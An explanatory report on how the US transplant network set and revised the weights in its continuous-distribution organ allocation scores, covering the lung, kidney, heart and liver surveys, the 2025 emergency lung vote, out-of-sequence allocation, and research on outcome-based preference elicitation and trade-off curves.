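According to Messick (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*, the board chose continuous distribution for every organ in 2018. Hearts are still allocated using classes based on urgency, age group, blood type and distance from the donor, and patients within each class are ranked by waiting time. These classes cause problems at their boundaries. Farr (2022), in *The Continuous Distribution Model*, gives the example of two transplant centres 24 miles apart, on the New York and New Jersey sides of the George Washington Bridge. They belonged to different donation areas, and their patients had very different chances of a transplant.

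A composite allocation score has no such boundaries, but its designers have to decide how much urgency makes up for a longer journey. The old rules also implied a tradeoff between the two, though nobody had stated it as a number.

### What the old lung rules implied

UNOS staff estimated the weights implicit in past match runs before asking anyone what the weights should be. They used revealed preference analysis, which works like a discrete choice experiment with match runs in place of survey answers. UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation* explains that the model compares the top candidate in a match run with everyone below, then the second candidate with everyone below that, and so on down the list. Each step resembles a respondent's pick from a set in best-worst scaling, so the same logit formula can turn the rankings into weights. The analysts had more than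 6,000 match runs, many with thousands of candidates, and their simple score had a correlation of 80% to 90% with the real order.

Proximity between the donor's hospital and the candidate's accounted for 81% of that score, according to Farr. The lung allocation score, which combined urgency and benefit, came second, followed by priority for children and then blood type. James Alcorn, a policy strategist at UNOS, recalled that many people were shocked.

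The 81% weight on distance reflects the old policy's rule, which used distance as a boundary between classes. A weighted sum can imitate a boundary only by giving distance so much weight that hardly anything else can make up for it. The figure is therefore not evidence that anyone on the earlier committees believed nearness mattered four times as much as everything else combined. Even so, someone close to death could miss out on a lung because they were just outside the boundary.

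### How the committee set the lung weights

The Lung Committee ran its survey in 2020 using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). Rebecca Goff, a UNOS research scientist, says the team chose AHP over other methods because patients and donor families could use it as easily as clinicians could. The survey took about 15 minutes. Farr's summary of the results, headed "Different Populations, Different Priorities", compares the general public, patients, transplant hospitals, laboratories and organ procurement organisations.

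The survey did not fix the weights. Each committee considers its results alongside other analyses and, as Messick puts it, is ultimately responsible for the weights it proposes. For lungs, the policy that took effect in March 2023 had these:

- 25% for expected survival on the waiting list over the next year, which measures urgency
- 25% for expected survival over five years after a transplant
- 15% for biology that makes a suitable donor hard to find
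- 25% for patient access, of which 20 points go to candidates under 18 and 5 to people who have donated an organ
- 10% for placement efficiency, meaning how near the candidate is to the donor

An AHP calculation would almost never produce five such round figures, so the committee must at least have adjusted the survey results. The figures differed most from the old policy, with distance falling from 81% of the implied score to 10% of the actual one.

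Some choices needed less value judgement than they seemed to. Blood type, antibodies and height can each make it hard to find a donor. The designers measured all three by the share of donors a candidate cannot use, instead of asking in a survey which matters most. By Farr's figures, a candidate with type O blood cannot use 50% of donors, one with type B cannot use 38%, and one with type AB can use all of them. A candidate whose antibodies react to half of donors is in the same position as one with type O blood. Someone 139 cm tall with one group of lung diseases cannot use 90% of donors. People still have to judge how steeply points should rise as the share grows. Dennis Lyu, the committee's vice chair, later cited a 2023 change to the blood type scale, which did not change the weights, as proof of how powerful a rating scale can be.

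Simulations also shaped the result. In them, the proposed policy reduced waiting-list deaths by more than a third, consistent with the range that Valapour and colleagues found for several sets of weights. Lungs traveled farthest for the most urgent patients, and distances changed much less for the others.

### The kidney exercise

The Kidney Committee ran its own survey from January 27 to March 23, 2022. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, counts 431 participants. About 65% were transplant hospital professionals, 11% other transplant, medical or research professionals, 10% patients, 8% staff of procurement organisations, 6% laboratory professionals, and 1% members of the general public or others. Most of the patient group were transplant recipients and their relatives, so people still waiting for a kidney had very little say.

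Larkin warns the committee that "this is not a public opinion survey" and offers two sets of overall ratings. One counts every participant equally, so it leans towards the views of hospital professionals. The other gives each of six groups the same weight. The smallest group has only 1% of the 431 participants, so about four people determine a sixth of the result, and each has dozens of times the influence of a hospital professional. Neither set can compensate for the missing views of people who did not take part.

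Participants compared eight attributes in 28 pairs, each in the form of a short patient profile. The results fit a single order:

1. A medically urgent candidate who can no longer have dialysis
2. A candidate who is extremely hard to match biologically
3. A child or a prior living donor, between whom participants split
4. A candidate whose expected lifespan suits a long-lasting kidney
5. A candidate who has waited 10 to 15 years
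6. A candidate who needs a kidney after a liver transplant
7. A candidate a short drive from the donor hospital

Long waiting came near the bottom here, while the Australian public ranked it first of 29 principles. The make-up of the sample may explain part of the difference, since Australian professionals ranked it only ninth. The question also differed, because Americans compared a long wait with imminent death or with what might be a patient's only chance of a compatible kidney.

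The profile for nearness originally left the range of distances unstated. Four days after the survey opened, the organisers added an instruction to assume that the other candidate was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. Earlier respondents may have pictured two hospitals in the same state, but their answers were combined with the later ones to calculate a single weight.

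Some objections in the comments are hard to capture in a weight. Several participants thought nearness should count much more for kidneys of lower expected quality, which deteriorate more during hours in transit. A fixed weight applies to every kidney, so following this advice would require different weights or ratings for different donors. Another participant objected to comparing children with candidates who had a long life expectancy, because children can usually expect longer survival anyway. This double counting of youth and survival also makes choice experiments harder to interpret.

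### Livers and hearts

Messick notes that patients and caregivers set different priorities from hospital professionals in the liver exercise of early 2023. In the heart exercise, which drew 702 responses between January 23 and March 19, 2024, the five groups ranked all seven factors in the same order.

| Factor | Patients and caregivers (138) | General public (66) | Hospital professionals (396) | Procurement professionals (90) | Laboratory professionals (12) |
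|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly urgent | 37.5% | 36.5% | 37.2% | 37.9% | 37.8% |
| Child | 22.4% | 24.5% | 24.9% | 24.5% | 22.2% |
| Prior living donor | 13.8% | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Hard to match | 10.9% | 10.1% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Good outcome after transplant | 6.7% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Long wait | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Very nearby | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

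The overall weights Messick reports, such as 37.4% for urgency, match an unweighted average of the five columns. Twelve laboratory professionals therefore counted for as much as 396 people from transplant hospitals. This made almost no difference here because the columns are so similar. For livers, where the groups disagreed, the same averaging could have changed the weights considerably.

The Heart Committee's members had expected urgency and children to come first in the survey weights. They were surprised by the 14.1% for prior living donors, but reasoned that it made sense because many patients and caregivers had responded and would want to encourage donation. The table doesn't support this explanation, because patients and caregivers gave prior donors 13.8%, the same as hospital professionals, and the general public gave them more.

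Members also thought the weight for a very nearby candidate looked too low, and suggested that it might have to rise for the attribute to make allocation more efficient. They asked for more public comment on it, especially from professionals. They had some reason to question the survey result, because nearness differs from the other factors in that hardly anyone thinks living close to a donor gives a person a moral claim to a heart. Nearness matters because shorter journeys save time and money and may save organs. How much weight it needs depends on facts about logistics that a 15-minute survey does not supply, and the committee had seen donor lungs travelling farther since 2023. It would have been better to ask the public how much delay, cost or loss of organs they would accept to reach sicker patients.

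The committee included good outcomes after transplant in the survey because people had asked for them, but planned to leave them out of the first version of the score. Their 6% weight would then have had to go to other attributes, in proportions that no participant had chosen.

### What happened to lung patients after 2023

Early results for lungs were mostly good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of national and multicentre studies, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival after surgery. Access seems to have improved for short candidates, women and some patients with many antibodies. Patients with type O blood, the most highly sensitised patients, and those at hospitals that turn down many offers remained at a disadvantage. These findings compare the periods before and after the change, so other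 developments could account for some of the improvement, as a federal representative told the committee in 2025.

The new score also made each match run harder to manage. OPTN (2025), in its summary of the Lung Committee's October 30 meeting, reports that about 75% of match runs end with an acceptance within the first 25 places on the list, so those places matter most. The median number of different transplant programmes in them rose from roughly 8 to 15, while the number of local programmes fell. In match runs with at least one child, the median number of children in the first 25 places rose from zero to about two. By November 2025, the median distance lungs travelled was 500 nautical miles (OPTN, 2025).

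A procurement organisation has to make more calls when more programmes are involved. The time allowed for a reply is an hour for the first offer and half an hour for each later offer, so a committee member estimated that working through 20 candidates could take at least 11 hours. Staff often start making lung offers only after they have worked through the heart list. Meanwhile, the donor's family is waiting, and the hospital may need its operating room.

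### Organs that leave the ranked list

Staff who run short of time sometimes skip ahead to a hospital they expect to accept the organ. This is called allocation out of sequence, which means giving an organ to someone other than the next candidate on the ranked list. In 2024, about 15% of lungs and one in five organs overall were allocated this way. Representatives of HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, told the committee that about 90% of patients on the waiting list had been passed over this way at least once.

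Patients, professionals and committees can spend years settling how much urgency should count, but the weights have no bearing on an organ that staff place by phoning a familiar surgeon. Skipped patients also have no way of knowing they were skipped. Some out-of-sequence placements are hard to avoid, though. If a surgeon turns down a lung in the operating room, going back to the top of the list may mean that nobody gets it. One committee member thought that some organs would always have to go out of sequence for this reason.

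HRSA believed the 2023 policy had made the problem worse. Compliance fell after the policy began. The drop was largest in the Northeast and Midwest, where the policy had changed allocation greatly, and smaller in the West, where it had changed allocation little. This regional pattern is better evidence of the policy's effect than the national trend alone, although the regions differ in other ways. HRSA also found more skipping when more programmes appeared near the top of the list.

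Committee members doubted that the number of programmes was the main cause. Most skipping happened early in the match run, before staff had contacted many hospitals, and a few procurement organisations did most of it. A HRSA representative answered that staff who see a long list of hospitals may decide at the outset to go to one likely to accept. Another suggested that skipping had become a learned behaviour. If so, shortening the list might not undo it.

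### The November 2025 vote

On October 16, 2025 the board asked the Lung Committee to look for changes to the score that would reduce skipping. The committee recommended monitoring the procurement organisations concerned more closely, starting efficiency measures the board had already approved sooner, and running further simulations. It opposed any change to the score expected to increase deaths on the waiting list. Several members also wanted to let staff make offers in batches. On November 7 the board asked for a policy proposal in time for its meeting on the 20th.

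On November 17, the committee saw simulations of three new rating scales for distance. In the most promising version, placement efficiency would get 15% of the score, and its points would drop to a quarter of the maximum between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. In the simulation, the median number of programmes in the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14, and lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Transplant rates fell slightly for children and perhaps for the shortest candidates.

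According to OPTN (2025), all 12 members who voted preferred to leave the score unchanged and keep watching the data. Lyu then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose the version with a 15% weight and three abstained. Three days later the board rejected the committee's advice and approved the increase as an emergency action by 30 votes to 2, using the weight from the committee's fallback option (OPTN, 2025).

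To make room for the extra five points, the board shrank everything else in proportion. The other attributes had shared 90 points and now had to share 85, so each weight is multiplied by 85/90. For urgency,

25 × 85/90 = 23.61

| Part of the score | Weight from 2023 | Weight after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Hard-to-match biology | 15 | 14.17 |
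| Under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Prior living donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

Proportional scaling preserves the ratios among the other attributes' weights, so urgency and survival after transplant still count equally. But distance now counts for 59% more relative to each of them, which is easy to miss when the change is described as "five points." The full range of placement efficiency used to be worth 10/25, or 40%, of the full range of urgency, and is now worth 15/23.61, or about 64%.

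Suppose candidate A has 40 points from everything except placement, and a placement rating of 0.2. Candidate B, who is nearer to the donor, has 35 points from everything except placement, and a placement rating of 0.6.

| | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 42.0 | 40 × 85/90 + 0.2 × 15 = 40.8 |
| Candidate B | 35 + 0.6 × 10 = 41.0 | 35 × 85/90 + 0.6 × 15 = 42.1 |

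A would have received the first offer under the old weights, but B receives it under the new ones. Given the gap in their placement ratings, A used to need a lead of more than 4 points on everything else to get the first offer, and now needs a lead of more than about 6.4 points on the same scale.

The example keeps the placement ratings fixed, but the policy changed those too. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes a single distance scale that replaces the separate scales for travel and proximity. Lyu noted that under the old scales, everyone within 1,000 nautical miles received about 70% of the points. If the new scale follows the committee's fallback, a candidate at 1,000 nautical miles goes from about 7 points out of 10 to 3.75 out of 15. The gap between that candidate and one next to the donor grows from about 3 points to more than 11. Lyu worried that such changes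 would move allocation back towards the old circles.

### The case for the change and the case against

The board and HRSA had several reasons for acting. HRSA said that the law requires the network to have a policy its members follow, and that skipping had exposed the network to legal costs that took money away from patients. Skipping had recently declined, but board members doubted that the decline would last once staff no longer felt watched. They also wanted to clear the way for continuous distribution of other organs. HRSA argued that the framework was meant partly to be easy to adjust, so the network could make a change, check the results after about two months and correct any harm. Its representatives considered the forecasts of extra deaths partly speculative, because they came from models in which staff follow the list, and in 2024 staff often had not.

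The recent decline was also the opponents' best argument. By November, skipping of lungs had fallen nearly to its level before continuous distribution, with no change to the score. The simulated benefit was also modest, since going from 16 programmes to 14 would undo only about a quarter of the increase since 2023. When a committee member asked whether anyone could model the effect on compliance, they were told that human behaviour is too unpredictable. The simulations could therefore estimate how much the change might harm patients, but not whether it would achieve its purpose.

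Two months is also a short time to detect harm. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the network's data, said that deaths on the lung waiting list are rare enough that a real increase might not be statistically significant. Patients could instead become sicker before their transplants, which would not show up in a count of deaths. The registry's representatives worried most about candidates with more than one disadvantage, such as short women with type O blood. They often need lungs from far away, and one representative suggested that hospitals might try to make up for these patients' reduced access in ways that led to more skipping.

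Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient organisation, also objected to the process, complaining that the board had acted without clear public communication or patient engagement. The rules allow an emergency action to precede public comment, but the new weights took effect only in May 2026, more than five months after the vote, which left enough time for a six-week comment period. OPTN (2026) opened comments on May 20, when the change was already in force.

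Biological disadvantage categories supplied only 0.83 of the five points moved to placement efficiency, while urgency, survival after transplant and patient access supplied 1.39 each. The University of Minnesota's lung programme therefore went too far when it described the change as moving points from "biological disadvantage categories". Its concern is still reasonable, because someone who can use very few donors depends more than others on lungs from a distance. The Hermansky-Pudlak Syndrome Network gave the example of people with this rare disorder, who bleed easily and often need platelet transfusions, which can cause antibodies that rule out many donors. For those who develop lung scarring, a transplant is the only treatment that extends life. A laboratory director commented that he had seen no modelling for highly sensitised patients.

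Some procurement organisations questioned a change meant to make their work easier. In a comment to OPTN, LifeLink of Florida supported the aim of reducing skipping but asked the board to explain why it had departed from the committee's recommendation. Infinite Legacy argued that efficiency should not come at the expense of urgency.

The volume of comments is harder to interpret because the Lung Transplant Foundation, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation and 17 other patient organisations ran a campaign with a template letter, which nearly 350 people had used by shortly before the deadline. Many of the published comments repeat the same four objections word for word. The comments show that a well-organised group of patients and families cares a great deal about the policy, but neither they nor the board's vote show how the wider public would weigh distance from the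 donor against how sick a patient is. Nobody ran a new survey, although the change altered a weight that the community had helped to set.

Comments closed on July 3, 2026, and the board has yet to decide whether to make the change permanent. Under its November resolution, the emergency weights expire in May 2027, twelve months after they took effect, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces them first.

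### The pause for other organs

Allocation out of sequence also halted the move to continuous distribution for kidneys, pancreases, livers and hearts. In July 2025 HRSA announced that the OPTN would pause all new policy work on the framework until it had made meaningful progress on that problem (HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025)). Lung allocation continued under its existing score.

The reasons were partly financial. Lynch (2025), who heads HRSA's organ transplant branch, told the board in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* that the network had limited money and more urgent work, including the safety of organ donation. Lynch said that before resuming, the network would have to submit a plan for reducing skipping in lung allocation and another for monitoring and limiting it in the next organ to adopt the framework, possibly the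 heart. These conditions help explain why the board was in a hurry over lungs.

In September 2025, the chair of the Heart Committee told members that the pause should last months, up to roughly a year (OPTN, 2025). Members feared losing momentum and the knowledge they had built up. In January 2026, HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) described the pause as lasting until the network completed its remedies for skipping. By then, a working group had drafted three proposals: a formal definition of an organ offer, a faster route for hard-to-place kidneys, and ways to improve compliance. In June, eleven months after the pause began, HRSA was still developing public data on skipping for each organ (OPTN, 2026). A board member had asked for these data to judge the lung change.

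If the kidney project resumes, its committee will have survey answers from early 2022, in which participants put nearness last. They answered before anyone knew how far lungs would travel under continuous distribution or how often staff would skip the list. Some might still put nearness last after learning what happened with lungs, but the committee would have to survey them again to find out.

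## Asking about outcomes instead of patients

In the surveys behind the American scores, people said how much urgency or nearness should count, and committees used simulations to see how such weights would affect patients. In outcome-level elicitation, people instead compare the overall results of whole policies, such as how many patients die waiting and how many years of life each organ adds. Software then looks for a rule that produces the results they prefer. Johnston and colleagues used this approach for critical care beds, but only to choose among 25 ready-made policies. A heart study published in October 2026 builds a new policy from the answers.

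### Ends and means

Most people have views about deaths and fairness, but few can say how a 10% weight on distance would affect either. Two respondents who both want to save as many lives as possible may give urgency very different weights because they disagree about how many of the sickest patients survive surgery. Averaging their weights then treats this factual disagreement as a difference in values.

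In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues make a similar argument from their experience helping to design the 2023 lung score. They think that people who debate weights are "mixing apples & oranges", and that ethical theory and public opinion are more useful for deciding which results to aim for.

The economist Alvin Roth (2021), in *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system*, raised a related concern about the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). He called it an orderly way to combine opinions, but one that can't account for how each attribute affects transplant outcomes or how the weights might change incentives for diagnosis and treatment. The article he was discussing did provide for simulations once the community had agreed on a system, so outcomes would be considered, though only at that late stage. His concern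 about incentives is harder to address. Even if people are asked about outcomes, somebody still has to predict how hospitals will respond to the new rule.

### Six results of a heart policy

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of heart allocation policies by six outcomes. The table shows one pair from their survey.

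| Result | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average life-years gained per heart | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| One-year survival among listed patients who get no transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year of listing | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% |
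| Average distance a heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles |

Life-years gained are the years a recipient is predicted to live with the heart minus the years they would have lived without it. Hard-to-match patients have type O blood or antibodies against more than half of donors. The screen also converted the differences to yearly totals, so respondents could see that B meant 692 fewer deaths but 55 fewer transplants for disadvantaged communities. They could choose A, B or "too close to call".

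The policies shown were hypothetical, and some may have been impossible to achieve. Zilberstein and colleagues designed them this way so that the weights would still be usable when the supply of hearts or the state of medicine changes. The drawback is that people may spend their time on trade-offs that no real policy offers.

### How the software narrows down the weights

The method assumes that each person values a policy by a weighted sum of its six results. A composite allocation score uses the same formula, but to score patients instead of policies. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without an assumption like this, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of results.

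Like the software that Johnston and colleagues tested, this one uses each answer to rule out some sets of weights, but it works in two phases:

1. It starts with every possible way of dividing the weight among the six results.
2. It shows two policies chosen so that either answer will rule out a large share of the remaining possibilities.
3. It discards the weights that conflict with the answer and asks again, up to 30 times. If the remaining weights are close enough together, it stops.
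4. Otherwise the second phase begins. The software lists millions of policy profiles, each standing for one set of weights, and removes those that the earlier answers rule out.
5. It draws a small random sample from the list, and the respondent puts the sample in order through further paired comparisons.
6. It removes every profile that this order shows cannot be the favourite. It repeats steps 5 and 6 until few profiles are left, then finds the favourite among them.

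A profile can stand for a set of weights because the software builds the list so that all the profiles, if drawn as arrows, have the same length. A person's favourite is then the one that points in the same direction as their weights.

The first phase is quick but can stall before the weights are precise. The second always finishes, but on its own it needed more than 100 questions to reach high precision with artificial respondents. The combined method guarantees an answer within 0.05 of a person's true weights only if that person never makes a mistake. On this scale, two people who care about entirely different results are 1.41 apart. The result was much less reassuring when Zilberstein and colleagues simulated large errors, though the distance stayed below 0.35.

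### What 26 people preferred

The researchers circulated the survey in academic communities, and 26 people finished it. Each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The table shows how they divided the weight, and the standard deviation measures how much individuals differed.

| Result | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
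| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Rate for hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Rate for disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With only 26 participants, the first two means are uncertain by about 0.07 and 0.08 in either direction, so another 26 people from the same communities could easily have put survival on the waiting list first. Participants seem more deeply split over hard-to-match patients. Weights can't be negative, so a standard deviation well above the mean implies that a few people gave this group a lot of weight while most gave it very little. Zilberstein and colleagues used the plain average, which people can shift by answering strategically and which matches neither view.

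Each person then answered ten more randomly chosen questions to test the weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly. This figure includes 12 answers of "too close to call", which counted as errors unless the two policies tied exactly. Without them, it is 80.0%. A more lenient count, which also accepts predictions where the weights favoured the wrong policy by up to 0.1, gives 91.2%, but it leaves out errors on close decisions, where the exact weights matter most.

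If these respondents made errors as often as people do on hard kidney choices, even their true weights would predict only about 85% of their answers, so 80% would be a good result. But nobody answered the same question twice, so their error rate is unknown. Zilberstein and colleagues also don't compare the weights with a simple rule such as always choosing the policy with more life-years.

Zilberstein and colleagues did compare the weights with language models. Thirteen respondents had explained some of their choices in writing, and three models used these explanations and the earlier answers to predict the test answers. The best attempt, by a model that had also been given the person's weights, scored 79.2%, while the weights alone scored 82.3%, a difference of four answers in 130. They take this as support for the weighted sum, but the support is fairly weak, because a model with the wrong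 rule can predict kidney choices almost as well as one with the right rule.

### From weights to a heart policy

To turn the average weights into a policy, the researchers replayed American records from 2019. They used a program with data on every later donor and patient to compute the best possible allocation for January to March. They then trained a neural network to imitate that allocation without data on later donors and patients. The network adds a correction to each patient's predicted gain in life-years, and the patient with the highest total gets the heart.

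The test period was April to December 2019. The competitive ratio compares the value of a policy's results, by the respondents' average weights, with the value of the best allocation possible with perfect foresight:

competitive ratio = value of the policy / value with perfect foresight

The ratio is 0.308/0.466, or 0.66, for the present tiers and 0.441/0.466, or 0.95, for the new policy. The table also includes a rule that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life-years.

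| | Present policy | Most life-years | New policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate for disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate for hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
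| Average distance (miles) | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Competitive ratio | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The simple rule achieves about 92% of the improvement without a survey. The survey mainly added fairness. Compared with the simple rule, the new policy yields about a tenth of a life-year less per heart, but more patients from disadvantaged communities and more hard-to-match patients get transplants. Hearts would travel 20% farther than under the present policy. Respondents hardly minded the extra distance, but they may not have known how much a longer journey can damage a heart, which lasts only about four hours outside the body.

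Survival on the waiting list had the second-largest weight but almost no influence on the result. Even perfect foresight would have raised waiting-list survival by only 0.3 percentage points, while the two policies shown earlier differed by nearly 14. Respondents spent much of their effort on a trade-off that these policies don't offer. A survey limited to achievable results could have asked more about fairness and distance, where the policies do differ.

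### Whether the gains are real

The increase from 4.53 to 10.10 life-years per heart is a prediction. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so a statistical model estimates it. The replay appears to use the same estimates both to choose patients and to measure their gain, which exaggerates the gain. If 100 compatible patients would each gain exactly 5 years, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 2 years around the truth, the patient with the highest estimate would seem to gain about 10 years. Patients do differ in how much they would gain, so part of the improvement is probably real, but the replay can't show how much.

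It also assumes that hospitals would behave as they did in 2019. In their paper on incentives, Anagnostides and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, warn that models trained on past data may fail if they don't account for how people respond to a new policy, as hospitals responded when balloon pumps began to give patients priority. Hospitals are also rated on whether transplanted organs survive for one year, so they might decline a heart that the new policy offered to a patient with much to gain over ten years but a risky first year. Behaviour can also change quickly. After federal scrutiny began in 2025, the share of organs allocated out of sequence fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026.

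The sample is a further problem. Fourteen of the 26 respondents had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, 15 lived in the Northeast, and none were listed as Black. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that 26 is comparable to the number of large heart transplant centres in the United States, but the respondents were not chosen to represent those centres. The researchers excluded another 22 people, who quit after an average of 8.3 questions. Some may have quit out of boredom, and others because they disliked trading deaths against miles.

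Patients might well have answered differently. In *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*, dialysis patients and transplant recipients rarely argued for getting the most health out of each organ. They cared more about equal access and about giving organs to people who would look after them. The heart study shows that the method can turn answers into a working policy, but it is not evidence that the American transplant community wants that policy.

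### Duties to particular people

In the 2024 national heart survey, children and prior living donors had the second- and third-largest weights. Neither group appears among the six outcomes, and the simulation covered only adults. Software optimized only for those outcomes would not prioritize prior living donors for having donated.

Adding a seventh result, such as the share of past donors who get a heart, would help only partly, because a percentage gives each member of a small group more influence than each member of a large one. On the sample screen, about 1,000 patients came from disadvantaged communities and about 2,500 were hard to match. One more transplant raises the first group's rate by 0.1 percentage points and the second's by 0.04. If both rates run over the same range, the average weights make a transplant in the first group count more than twice as much as one in the second.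 Nobody was asked whether it should. With only ten past donors on the list, one transplant would move their rate by ten percentage points.

A weighted sum would also let good results elsewhere make up for passing over one of those ten donors. Someone who thinks that society owes each donor a place near the front would still object to passing over the tenth, even if the other nine got transplants and patients gained some extra life-years.

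A fixed limit on what the software may do fits this view better. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes a proposal by the medical ethicist Robert Veatch to rank duties such as equal treatment above good consequences, so that a policy pursues the most benefit only within the limits set by justice. Lin (2025) applies a similar idea to livers in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*. The rule maximises expected benefit after transplant, but ignores predicted differences between patients that are too uncertain. It also doesn't pass over a patient at high risk of dying soon for a small or doubtful gain.

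Such limits also need numbers, since someone has to decide what counts as a high risk or a small gain. A survey could ask: "How high must a patient's risk of dying this month be before it is wrong to pass them over for a slightly better result?" That is again a question about patients, so asking about outcomes can't entirely replace the older kind of survey.

Patients also deserve an explanation. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution* lists transparency and autonomy beside utility and equity. With a composite score, a doctor can tell a patient how many points each attribute contributed. The correction in the new heart policy comes from a neural network with three hidden layers, so it is much harder to explain or dispute. Zilberstein and colleagues note that other methods could replace this one, so a transplant network could instead use their outcome weights to search for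 a composite score to publish.

### Trade-off curves

Committees have already used a less ambitious method that leaves the final choice to people. It calculates the best achievable combinations of two results, such as deaths and distance, and plots them as a curve. Members then argue about where on the curve the policy should be.

Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, did this for livers. They compared several families of policies, including districts, circles around the donor's hospital, and a continuous score:

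score = MELD − λ × distance

MELD measures how urgently a patient needs a liver, and λ sets how many MELD points each mile of distance counts against a patient. At a λ of 0.02 per mile, a patient 300 miles farther away needs 6 more MELD points to rank equally. When λ is zero, distance doesn't matter and the sickest patient in the country comes first. The researchers ran each policy 20 times on data from 2010 and 2011, recording deaths, travel, and how much the typical MELD at transplant varied between areas. A large variation means that patients in some places have to become sicker than others before they get a liver. The comparison included options that the national registry had already simulated, so policymakers could compare those with the alternatives.

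For lungs, the curves explain two of the round figures in the 2023 score. Papalexopoulos and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of weights, simulated each one 20 times, and fitted simple formulas that predict the results of any other set almost instantly. They could then search for the weights with the fewest predicted deaths at a given travel distance, without widening differences in access by blood type or height.

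Deaths fell as the weight on placement efficiency fell, but below about 10% each further reduction saved few more lives and added a lot of travel. The committee chose 10%. A second analysis calculated the lowest transplant rate that children could face at each level of priority. An informal estimate had suggested that priority for children should make up 30% of the score, but the transplant rate levelled off once that weight reached 15% to 20%, and the committee chose 20%.

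The bend at 10% is useful, but choosing where to stop still requires a value judgment. Going below 10% would still have saved some lives, and a person who cares little about flights would have done so. The committee had also decided beforehand that survival on the list and survival after transplant should have equal weight. The curve shows the best policies given that decision, but it doesn't show whether the decision was right.

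The lung forecast also underestimated travel distance. At a 10% weight, the simulation predicted a median journey of about 175 nautical miles, but the actual median was 500 by November 2025. The simulation used patients from 2009 to 2011 and assumed that hospitals would accept offers much as before. Other changes since then may also have lengthened journeys. If the committee had known the actual distance, it might have chosen a different point on the curve, and the board might not have raised the weight to 15% in an emergency.

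Checking a simulation against past data is a useful minimum test. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* closely reproduced the waiting list, removals and transplants from 2006 to 2017. When the researchers simulated ending a programme for older patients, overall transplant survival rose slightly and younger adults waited less, but older patients had worse access. However, reproducing what happened under the old rules doesn't test how doctors would react to new ones.

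### Fifty thousand kidney policies

Curves are of limited use if each new idea takes months to test. The kidney committee requested a simulation on March 28, 2023 and received the report on July 11, according to SRTR, the registry that runs the network's simulations. OPTN's *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution of Kidney* describes a first round that covered extreme policies and a second that refined them.

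Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They then simulated 50,000 policies. At one simulated year per policy, this would take a single computer about nine days, compared with 34 years using the old software. Committee members could explore the results and search for better policies on an interactive website. The researchers also highlight four policies that balance the objectives differently. The new software uses the same model of allocation as the old one, so its results are no more accurate.

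Faster simulation also makes it easier to see which patients would do worse under a new policy. In *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation*, an optimised score reduced simulated deaths over three years from 7,771 to 7,679 and shortened the average distance livers travelled. A committee that saw only these overall figures would have missed that deaths among patients with type A blood rose from 2,962 to 2,976, and that livers for the most urgent patients travelled 686 nautical miles on average instead of 433.

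The kidney committee did look at individual groups when it discussed simulated results on July 31, 2023. For patients whose antibodies rule out 99.5% to 99.9% of donors, members thought a slight loss of access might be tolerable if it brought their access in line with other patients'. For patients whose antibodies rule out more than 99.9%, members reaffirmed that access must not fall below its simulated level under the current policy. This is the kind of limit that Lin proposes.

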